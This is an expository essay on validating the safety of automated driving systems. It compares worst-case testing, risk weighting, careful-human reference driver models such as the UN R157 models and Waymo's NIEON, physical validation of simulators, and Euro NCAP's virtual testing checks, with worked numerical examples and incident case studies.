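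Recordings of ordinary driving contain few extreme values, so analysts fit a curve to the common values and extend it. Suppose 2.3 per cent of drivers exceed the average reaction time by more than some amount. If reaction times follow a bell curve, about 1 driver in 32,000 exceeds the average by more than twice that amount. If the frequency instead falls sixteenfold each time the excess doubles, about 1 driver in 700 does, which is about 45 times as many. Analysts could not tell from a few hundred recorded drivers which curve is right. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two such models in large traffic simulations. The bell curve consistently underestimated crash risk, while a curve with a slower-falling tail gave crash rates in line with real ones.

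Even correct frequencies go out of date, for example when a city builds new roads. Automated vehicles may also change them. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which presents a traffic model of the kind these tests use, warns that people might drive differently around an automated vehicle. If so, weights from recordings of human traffic would no longer match real traffic once the cars are in service.

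Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that risk is what matters but doubt that current scenario tests can measure it. Testers often decide when to stop by coverage, the share of a set of scenario combinations they have run. Even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs. Zhao and colleagues would have testers stop when the remaining risk is low enough for assessors to accept.

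They make a similar point about repairs. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test that finds many such faults looks productive but makes the system hardly any safer. Their mathematics also shows, however, that random driving is not always better. Suppose a tester divides a fixed number of runs equally among 20 classes of scenario, and the software has one fault, confined to one class. If that class makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, it gets 50 times as many runs as it would in random driving, so the tester is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up half of all driving, it gets a tenth as many runs, and random driving is more likely to find the fault.

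A simulator can also get the failure rate wrong. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a check for this with invented numbers. On the road, 17 of 500 scenarios end in a near miss (3.4 per cent). In the simulator, 45 of 2,000 do (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but gets only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91 per cent. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it, and 50,000 further runs then put its near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent.

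A safety case that presented that narrow range as the rate on the road would be misleading, because the 500 road scenarios leave the real rate anywhere between about 1.8 and 5.0 per cent, and more simulation can't narrow that. Crash rates are even harder to estimate. At 2 crashes in 100,000, a sample of 500 would almost always contain none. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that an unrepresentative sample could make an inaccurate simulator look accurate.

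### Putting a bound on what is unknown

Supporters of weighting can reply that data can put an upper bound on a frequency even when its exact value is unknown. Suppose a developer has recorded 30,000 encounters, three of them severe. The best estimate is 1 in 10,000, as in the table, but under standard rare-event statistics the developer can be 97.5 per cent confident only that the true figure is below about 2.9 in 10,000. Using that bound nearly doubles the estimated risk. With 300 severe encounters in 3 million, the bound is only 12 per cent above the best estimate. If a severe input never appeared in the 30,000 recordings, the developer can still be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 encounter in 10,000.

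Vaicenavicius and colleagues build a safety argument from bounds like these. Their target is less than one collision per 100,000 km, for a car that only has to stop for stationary objects. If traffic data show that objects appear less than once per 100 km, and tests show that the car's rate of failing to detect them in time is below 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two bounds shows that the car meets the target. The chance that either bound is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so two bounds with 97.5 per cent confidence each give a conclusion with at least 95 per cent confidence.

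Vaicenavicius and colleagues are equally cautious about errors that might coincide. As the car approaches an object, it estimates the distance several times, and multiplying the chances of each estimate being wrong would make it look very unlikely that all of them are wrong. They don't know how the errors depend on one another, so they count only the most reliable estimate.

In BMW's example, the risk that the car fails to brake depends heavily on how often its sensors miss the same pedestrian. The three sensors miss a pedestrian about 1, 2 and 3 times in 1,000, and the car brakes if any two detect the pedestrian. Werling and colleagues assume in a first analysis that the misses are independent, since a camera, a lidar and a radar work differently. At least two sensors then miss the same pedestrian 1.1 times in 100,000. If the misses coincided as often as the individual rates allow, at least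 two sensors would miss the same pedestrian 3 times in 1,000, about 270 times as often.

Zhao and colleagues recommend another cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete distribution of how likely each possible failure rate seems before testing, which few assessors could defend. The conservative version requires only a weaker statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000". It updates every distribution that fits the statement with the test results and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao and colleagues concede that finding and justifying suitable starting statements for driverless cars remains an open problem.

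These bounds bring back some of the pessimism that weighting was meant to avoid, since a cautious frequency multiplied by a cautious failure rate is more cautious than either. But unlike worst credible values, they become less severe as the developer records more driving. They hold only for traffic like that in the recordings.

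## The case for comparing the system with a careful human driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, however careful the driver. If a pedestrian steps out 7 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car will hit them even if the brakes come on at once, because stopping takes 7.1 m at a deceleration of 7 m/s². A risk estimate counts that collision the same as one the ADS could easily have avoided. A worst-case tester has to exclude it as not credible, although pedestrians do sometimes step out that close.

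A reference driver model can avoid this problem by counting a crash against the ADS only if a simulated careful human would have avoided it or made it milder. Suppose the careful driver responds in 0.75 s and the ADS in 1.0 s. With the pedestrian 15 m ahead on a dry road, the human just stops in time and the ADS hits the pedestrian at 5.5 m/s, so the crash counts. On the wet road from the earlier example, both hit the pedestrian, the ADS at 7.7 m/s and the human at 6.3 m/s, so the crash still counts. With the pedestrian 7 m ahead, both reach the pedestrian at full speed before braking, so the tester does not count the crash against the ADS.

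Since the human and the ADS face the same severe inputs, a critic can't fail the ADS by choosing conditions that nobody could handle. The tester also doesn't need to know how often those conditions occur. Li and colleagues had a similar aim when they tested only situations with a safe way out. A human standard is more lenient than theirs because people take time to notice a danger and respond to it, and the driver model determines how much more lenient it is.

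### When a cut-in counts as unpreventable

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex contains two driver models as guidance on which collisions are preventable. They apply when a car cuts in from the next lane, when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, and when the car ahead brakes.

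Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how the first model handles a cut-in:

1. The driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once it moves further out, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s.
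4. The deceleration builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s and stays there. The driver never steers.

These values determine how much room the driver needs. If the car is closing on the other one at u m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.15u metres before braking starts and by about 0.6u − 0.46 metres while the braking builds up. By then the closing speed has dropped by 2.28 m/s, and getting rid of the rest takes (u − 2.28)²/15.2 metres. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap at the start of step 2 is at least

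1.75u − 0.46 + (u − 2.28)²/15.2 metres,

assuming that the other car holds its speed and is fully in the way by the time the gap closes. The table compares this driver with a quicker and a slower one who brake equally hard.

| Closing speed | Gap needed, 0.5 s response (m) | Gap needed, UN model, 1.15 s (m) | Gap needed, 1.65 s response (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 5.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| 36 km/h | 14.5 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
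| 54 km/h | 26.7 | 36.4 | 43.9 |

At a closing speed of 36 km/h, a cut-in 22 m ahead is preventable and one 20 m ahead is not. An ADS that crashes in the first fails. If it crashes in the second, the case drops out of the requirement, even if the ADS responds in 0.5 s and needed only 14.5 m. Making the scenario more severe has turned a failure into an excused crash, which could not happen in a worst-case test. (The regulation also has a broader sentence, under which a system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Read literally, it would still cover the cut-in at 20 m.)

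The last column shows the effect of regulators choosing a slower driver. Half a second more response time would also excuse every cut-in between 21 and 26 m. Using a reference driver therefore shifts some of the argument from the severity of the scenario to the response time of the driver model, which is also a chosen input.

### How careful the model drivers are

Olleja and colleagues compared both UN models with real drivers. They used recordings from SHRP2, an American study that monitored the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years, and picked 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked. They reconstructed how both cars moved, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept its speed, and ran each model in the driver's place. This method, which reruns a recorded event with one thing changed, is called counterfactual simulation. If nobody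 reacted, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| | Human drivers | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 38 events | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

(The first model did not brake at all in four events, none of which ended in a collision. Its braking figures cover the other 34.)

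In all three of the first model's collisions, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model brakes a fixed time after the other car has drifted a set distance, regardless of that car's sideways speed. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide. When it has drifted 0.375 m, its side is still 0.475 m from the lane marking, and the model begins to brake 1.15 s later. By then, a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s is 0.1 m over the marking, and one moving at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 m over it. A person who sees a car coming across that fast tends to react sooner.

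The second model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent crash. It had no collisions, but in five events it braked more than 2 s before the human did, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

If the reference driver reacts too late, an ADS can pass while crashing in situations that ordinary people survive. A crash can also count as preventable when no human would have prevented it, if the reference driver reacts too early. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, swerves across. The second model may already have braked at the drift, which a careful human would probably have ignored.

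Thirty-eight events are a small sample, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. The sample also contains only near-crashes, so the human drivers were bound to score perfectly, but this probably raised their score very little, since only 3 of the 685 cut-ins in the original search were crashes. A bigger problem is that the database identified events partly by hard braking. A driver who saw the cut-in coming and slowed gently might not have been recorded, so the most careful drivers may be missing. If so, the second model's early braking could be closer to careful driving than the comparison suggests. The missing drivers do not explain the first model's poor result, because it crashed where ordinary volunteers did not.

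### Modelling surprise

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, built a reference driver model without a fixed response time. The model, called NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its response time is measured from when events depart from what the driver expected, and the model responds faster to a car ahead that suddenly brakes hard than to one that slows gradually. Olleja and colleagues found that the UN models lack this sensitivity to urgency, and they recommend considering Waymo's approach.

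Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes NIEON as a driver who does not exist in the human population, since nobody is always attentive. In simulations based on fatal crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, and Waymo's system by 93 per cent.

These figures cover only simulations in which the car had already got into a conflict. An ADS could do better than a human in every conflict and still crash more often if it got into more of them. For instance, a human who met 100 conflicts and avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions would have 37.5 collisions, while an ADS that met 200 conflicts over the same distance and avoided 75 per cent would have 50. Waymo's earlier work suggests that its system tends to get into fewer conflicts, since it prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal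 collisions in simulation without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. But the comparison with NIEON does not measure how well a human would avoid conflicts.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published the research behind it in *Nature Communications*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep surprise low. The simulated driver works roughly as follows:

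1. It judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image grows, and it can't detect very slow growth.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the vehicle. It favours paths that obey traffic rules, but less so once the vehicle has started to break them.
3. It scores how badly its own current plan is likely to turn out, and adds up the scores over time.
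4. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a better plan, which may combine braking and steering.

The plan can change again as the situation develops, whereas the UN models can only brake. Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three situations:

- **The car ahead brakes hard.** The human data were published results on how quickly and how hard people brake. The model reproduced the main patterns: people take longer to respond when the gap is longer, and brake harder when a collision is closer.
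- **An oncoming car swerves into the lane.** At the University of Leeds, 21 or 22 people had faced each of three swerves in a driving simulator. Most escaped when the other car crossed at a steep or a shallow angle, and most collided at the medium angle, which left no clear way out. The model did likewise, colliding in 82 per cent of runs at the medium angle. It did not reproduce the way people's steering times differed between the angles.
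- **A car turns into the lane without giving way.** In a Canadian simulator, 26 people had faced each of two versions. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of theirs, and both people and model collided far more often when the turning car did not stop first.

The third result is the most convincing because the researchers had set the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two situations and did not change them for the third. The model fits typical behaviour, but real response times vary more than the model's because it uses one set of parameters for everybody. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, but outsiders can check the results because the company has released the research code for non-commercial use.

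A model can fit human behaviour well without representing a careful driver. Schumann and colleagues aimed to reproduce what people do, including their collisions. When they let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate at the medium angle fell from 82 to 52 per cent. They kept the smaller number of plans because people under time pressure can consider only a few. That is a sensible choice for a model of human behaviour. But if a regulator adopted the same settings as a safety standard, the medium swerve would usually count as unpreventable. Someone would first have to decide whether a standard for careful driving should include the limits of the average volunteer in a simulator.

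### A child behind a parked SUV

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child got up and walked to the pavement. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model or give the response time.

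The claim is plausible, though limited. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², at full force from the start, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. The modelled human would therefore have begun braking 2.0 m later than the car, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. It would not be surprising for a computer to react that much faster than an attentive person. The earlier braking also matters, since an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

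Koopman (2026), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late. Koopman cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which reported that the collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In Koopman's view, a careful driver would have expected a child to appear and would already have slowed down. Koopman takes Waymo's comparison to be of the NIEON type, which starts when the child becomes visible and so assumes the human is driving at the same 17 mph as the car.

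He makes the same complaint about Zoox, another robotaxi company. One of its cars had hit an opening car door six days earlier, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. A careful driver who had just watched someone park on a busy shopping street might have slowed or moved over before the door opened.

On Waymo's own figures, the modelled human would have stopped short of the child if they had arrived at 10 mph instead of 17 mph. Let T be this driver's unknown response time in seconds, and assume braking at 8 m/s² as before. At 17 mph (7.60 m/s), the driver covers 7.60T metres before braking and another 1.16 m while slowing to 14 mph, so the child must have come into view 7.60T + 1.16 metres ahead. At 10 mph (4.47 m/s), the same driver needs 4.47T + 1.25 metres to stop. If the child appears at the same distance, the driver can stop in time with any response time above 0.03 s, and so any human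 could. With a response time of 1 s, for example, the driver has 8.8 m, needs 5.7 m and stops 3 m short of the child. The Waymo car would also have stopped in time if it had been doing 10 mph.

In this example, a quicker response makes the collision milder, but a lower speed prevents it. The calculation doesn't show that a careful driver would have been going 10 mph. A driver who takes 1 s to respond could have avoided the collision at up to 14 mph. One who takes 0.5 s would have had to be below about 13 mph, because a quicker driver whose impact speed is still 14 mph must have seen the child later. Koopman gives no measurements of how fast people drive past that school, and he accepts that outsiders don't know whether the car had already slowed for its surroundings.

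There is also a limit to how much caution anyone can demand of a driver. A driver with a response time of 0.5 s who had to be able to stop for a child appearing 3 m ahead could never pass a parked car at more than 9 mph. Few people drive that slowly on an ordinary street, and most would call it overcautious, though it seems much more reasonable outside a school at drop-off time. A reference driver therefore needs a rule for choosing its speed based on its surroundings, as well as a response time.

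NHTSA took up the same question when it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of its defect investigations, into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. When Koopman wrote, about a week after the collision, the agency had not announced any findings. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, was investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

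Regulation 157 has a similar gap. It requires a system to show "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could become imminent, for example with pedestrians or cars cutting in. Yet the first driver model in its annex does not react until the other car has left the middle of its lane. An ADS could match that model in every simulated cut-in and still follow traffic in a way no careful human driver would.

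Waymo says that the Reference Driver can model proactive avoidance, in which a driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. If so, it could answer Koopman's objection, because it would choose its own speed on the approach to the school. The published comparisons with people don't test this. In all three, another vehicle makes a sudden move and the simulated driver has to react to avoid a collision. Schumann and colleagues built on an earlier model that dealt with driving past obstructions, but they leave to future work how a driver perceives a pedestrian stepping into the street, as well as situations with several road users hidden from view. In the Santa Monica incident, a parked car had hidden the pedestrian.

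### Careful drivers in comparable places

Draft British rules would make the driver's behaviour before a conflict part of the standard. On 17 June 2026 the government opened a consultation on the safety principles that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. Automated vehicles would have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use would have to make the roads safer overall. The ten draft principles include predicting hazards and acting on them in good time, adapting driving to the road and the weather, and taking particular care around children and other vulnerable people. A car that approached a school too fast would fall short of these principles, even if it then braked very well for a child.

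The draft also sets conditions for any comparison with human drivers. The data should come from comparable locations and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. A developer defending a collision like the one in Santa Monica would therefore need to know how such drivers approach British schools at drop-off time. It could not learn this from near-crashes on American roads or from the Leeds experiment, which recorded how people respond to an oncoming car.

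The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, but the phrase "careful and competent" is still vague. The Department for Transport commissioned a study of public attitudes to this benchmark partly because earlier consultation and research had shown that it lacked a clear definition. The conditions on data don't supply one. A driver who passes a school at the speed limit can be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding and still be going too fast to stop for a child. If developers build their reference driver from people like that, it will be attentive but not necessarily careful.

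## The case for trusting simulation only where physical tests have checked it

A worst-case test, a risk estimate and a comparison with a careful driver all depend on the simulator's physics being accurate. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, all three can pass a car that would hit the pedestrian. The fourth view is that a safety case should rely on a simulation only within its validated range, the range of inputs for which someone has compared it with physical measurements and found it accurate enough.

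Severe inputs often lie outside the range that physical tests have checked. Drivers rarely encounter them, so recordings contain few examples, and staging them on a track is expensive or dangerous. A developer may have thousands of measurements of braking on dry asphalt but only a handful on a flooded road. A safety case built on severe inputs therefore relies mainly on simulator results that engineers have had little physical data to check.

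Model errors also matter more when inputs are severe, because there is less margin. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s can stop before reaching a pedestrian 25 m ahead if it brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more. The dry-road model assumes 7 m/s², so the real figure could be 64 per cent lower and the car would still stop in time. With a response time of 1.0 s on a wet road, the car needs 3.3 m/s² and the model assumes 4 m/s², so the car would hit the pedestrian if the real figure were 17 per cent lower. If the real road allowed only 3 m/s², a car that stopped with 2.5 m to spare in simulation would hit the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

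A worst-case tester can reply that the assumed values should be pessimistic enough to absorb such errors. But engineers would need to know in which direction the model is wrong, and they can be mistaken about this.

### Foam and the space shuttle

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. One of their tools was Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. According to the 2003 report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers had normally used Crater for small debris such as ice. They now applied it to a piece of foam up to 640 times the volume of the pieces behind its calibration. (The Board's own best estimate was 400 times.)

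Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted the depth of damage in calibration tests and because its equation ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were true, but the calibration tests had used small projectiles, and nobody had tested whether Crater also overpredicted damage from large ones.

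The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which was a carbon composite. The engineers had a similar model for this material, calibrated with ice, which predicted that debris would go through at impact angles above 15 degrees. Another analysis put the foam's impact angle at 21 degrees. The engineers still judged that the foam would not penetrate, because foam is less dense than ice. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a block of foam at a real wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 cm across.

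The engineers had no sound basis for either accepting Crater's result or correcting it. Crater modeled damage to tiles, and the fatal damage was elsewhere. But ignoring every unvalidated result would also have been dangerous, since it would have removed a reason for concern. When a simulation gives an alarming result outside its validated range, the sensible response is to treat the question as open and look for physical evidence. Some engineers did ask for images of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers did not obtain them.

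### Seven simulated cases on a track

For driving, engineers can measure how often a simulated verdict holds in the physical world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did so with a car running a 2019 version of the open-source program Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. (The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre.)

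About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, at a test site that the simulator reproduced in detail. Two had failed in simulation, three were marginal (safe, but close to failing cases) and two were clearly safe.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on track | Unsafe on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
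| Failing | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated verdict held in 19 of the 23 runs. It held in 14 of the 15 marginal and safe cases but in only 5 of the 8 failing ones, as someone who distrusts simulation at severe inputs would expect. The sample is too small to prove that the simulator is less reliable for failing cases, because if it were equally reliable for both groups, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about one time in ten.

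The distances agreed less well than the verdicts. In the unsafe track run of a marginal case, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Two more track runs of the same case gave distances of 6.36 m and 5.73 m, so a single track run could have given either verdict. Fremont and colleagues also measured the pedestrian's actual timing in some track runs, fed it back into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. The simulated paths resembled one another much more than they resembled the real one. Among the four runs they compared this way, the simulated and real paths differed most in the only run in which the car hit the dummy.

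Simulation was still a good way to choose what to test. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs. Running all 1,294 cases would have taken about 270 hours of track time, and a random selection would have contained one simulated failure in every 50 cases. By using the simulator to choose cases, the team found real failures within a day or so of runs, even though the simulator poorly predicted how close the car would come.

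### What a physical check has to compare

A simulation can match reality in one respect and not in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. They grouped the measures into families covering sensor data, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle and safety outcomes. Although 94 per cent of the studies reported some form of validation or measurement, only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one family.

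A safety verdict depends on the whole chain. A study may show that simulated camera images look real without showing that the car brakes for the same pedestrians in simulation as in reality. Even studies that cover several families of discrepancies do not necessarily show which ones change a verdict, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. Narrow studies can still be useful. An engineer improving a tyre model, for example, doesn't need to measure camera images. But a developer can't conclude from separate studies of tyres, cameras and traffic that a simulator with all three is valid.

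Rain shows how much a single number can hide. Some test tracks spray water from overhead nozzles to simulate rain, and testers usually describe the conditions by a nominal intensity in millimetres per hour. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two such facilities:

| Facility | Nominal intensity (mm/h) | Measured intensity (mm/h) | Difference |
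|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

At CARISSMA, the actual rainfall fell further short of the setting as the setting increased. A developer who used the 50 mm/h setting to claim that a car can see in 50 mm/h of rain would have tested it in only about 31 mm/h.

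In their own experiment, Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, all at one setting called "drizzle". Average intensity ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h across five parallel paths, so a sensor's exposure to rain depends on its path through the lane. The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. Much of the artificial rain consisted of small, slow drops. The researchers scored how closely the drop sizes and speeds on each path matched those of natural rain of similar intensity, with 1 as a perfect match. The two paths they judged best scored 0.43 and 0.46.

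They also checked whether a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, responded to a dummy in artificial rain as it does in natural rain. This is closer to what a safety case needs, since a sensor might not be affected by the difference between artificial and natural raindrops. But their reference data for natural rain stop at 20 mm/h, so the method has nothing to compare with the artificial rain of 80 mm/h and more that test facilities offer.

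A physical test is not automatically a check against reality. The water on a rain track is real, but it represents natural rain, and someone has to validate it just as they would a computer model.

### Random checks in car safety ratings

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars their safety stars, has turned physical checking into a procedure. It covers assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, in cars with a human driver. Each scenario has a grid whose cells combine, for instance, the car's speed with the part of its front that would hit the pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets carmakers fill in the grids by simulation, as follows:

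1. The carmaker compares its simulator with its own physical tests, including cases at the corners of the grids.
2. It simulates the tests and predicts a colour for each cell, from green for the best result to red for the worst.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random and tests the car in them on a track.
4. It compares the track data with the carmaker's simulation of the same cells. At least 75 per cent of the tests in a group of scenarios must match closely enough, or it rejects the simulation for that group.
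5. If the simulation falls short, the carmaker may be able to simulate the tests again.

Random selection prevents a carmaker from tuning its simulator only for the cells that Euro NCAP will test. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires three to five checks per scenario in the standard range, the basic form of the test, and two in the extended range, which adds other speeds and impact positions. Euro NCAP never picks a cell for which the carmaker predicted red. This is reasonable for a rating, because no carmaker gains by wrongly predicting that its own car will fail. The checks can therefore reveal where the simulator predicts a better result than the car achieves, but they are not designed to find wrongly predicted failures.

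The 75 per cent threshold is less reassuring. If a simulator is accurate in the milder three-quarters of the cells and wrong in the most severe quarter, it has about a 65 per cent chance of being accepted when Euro NCAP checks 12 cells at random. A separate threshold for the severe cells would make acceptance much less likely.

In the standard range, the simulated impact speed must be within 1 m/s of the measured one, a value Euro NCAP marked as provisional in the March 2025 version. This tolerance is strict when the car almost stops in time, but it allows larger errors in braking distance at higher impact speeds. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car that the simulation predicted would just stop in time will hit the pedestrian at 1 m/s if it needs 7 cm more braking distance. At an impact speed of 8 m/s, the same tolerance allows an error of more than a metre in the braking distance.

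In the extended range, the simulation no longer has to match the impact speed or the moment at which braking starts. It is judged only on how well its deceleration curve matches the measured one, after Euro NCAP has shifted the two curves so that braking starts at the same time. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a pedestrian. If the real car brakes equally hard but starts 0.3 s later, it hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. The simulation still passes, because the shifted curves are identical up to the impact. Euro NCAP also compares the impact speed on the track with the predicted colour, allowing a difference of 2 km/h, but in the extended range it does so in only two cells per scenario.

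Carmakers may also assume perfect perception, meaning that the simulated system recognises every object as soon as the real sensors would classify it under ideal conditions. The simulation can then show whether the car brakes early and hard enough once it has recognised a pedestrian, but not how often it fails to recognise one. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the only collision happened when the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, which a simulator with perfect perception could not have predicted.

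Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol gives credit for coping with rain, fog and low sun, but bases that credit on field data, without simulation or track tests. Its procedure for simulation and track tests is a good model for checking how a car brakes across ordinary speeds and positions, but a driverless car developer who copied it would still have to find evidence for severe conditions elsewhere.

### Using track tests to correct a simulation

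An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if engineers can measure its error. For example, they can repeat a random sample of the simulated cases on a track, subtract each simulated result from its track result, and add the average difference to the simulated average. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs give an average impact speed of 2.0 m/s. If the real car hits the dummy 0.4 m/s faster on average in 20 randomly chosen cases, the corrected estimate is 2.4 m/s.

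The correction is precise if the simulator is wrong by a similar amount each time. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 m/s, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.2 m/s. If the impact speeds themselves have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, a tester without a simulator would need about 220 track runs to get the same standard error.

Fremont and colleagues' figures give an idea of how this might work in practice. On average over the 23 runs, the car stayed 1.5 m further from the pedestrian on the track than in simulation. The simulator was therefore pessimistic on average, as Crater had been in its calibration tests. But the differences had a standard deviation of 2.8 m, compared with 3.2 m for the track distances themselves, so the simulator would have saved only about a quarter of the track runs. For the marginal case with the near miss, the average correction would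 have raised the predicted distance from 5.9 m to 7.4 m. In one run the car came within 1.9 m. (The seven cases were not a random sample, so these figures are only an illustration.)

Bayesian statistics offers another way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The analyst counts the simulation as a certain number of track runs and adds the real ones. Suppose the car avoids the pedestrian in 95 per cent of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 track runs. If the simulation counts as 100 track runs, the combined estimate is 94 per cent. If it counts as 10, the estimate is 88 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on how much weight the simulation gets, and the only good basis for deciding that is its record of agreement with earlier tests.

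Both methods are weak at severe inputs because they apply the error measured in tested cases to untested ones. This is sound if the tested cases are a fair sample of the rest, but track tests that include no flooded roads can't correct the simulator's results for flooded roads.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate the scene and the sensor data from patterns in recordings, instead of calculating them from equations. In 2026 Waymo announced one called the World Model, which it uses to simulate things its cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant.

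Such a simulator is attractive for severe cases because it can produce them without anyone building each one by hand, but it is hard to validate for those same cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that generated sensor data remain synthetic even when the generator has learned from real measurements. They also distinguish the real-world information used to build a simulator from the evidence for its accuracy. A million hours of real driving in the training data give the simulator plenty to learn from but don't establish that its lidar readings of a tornado are right.

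Developers could hold back some recordings of rare events from training, have the simulator recreate those events, and run the driving software on both the real and the generated sensor data. They could then check whether the software detects the same objects and brakes at the same time, because the verdict depends on that behavior, not on whether the images look convincing. How much they could test this way would depend on their recordings. A company with 50 recordings of people running out from behind parked cars could test that kind of event fairly well, but one with no recordings of tornadoes could check only parts of the scene, such as how its sensors respond to flying dust. As with artificial rain, one property could be right while others that affect the sensors are wrong.

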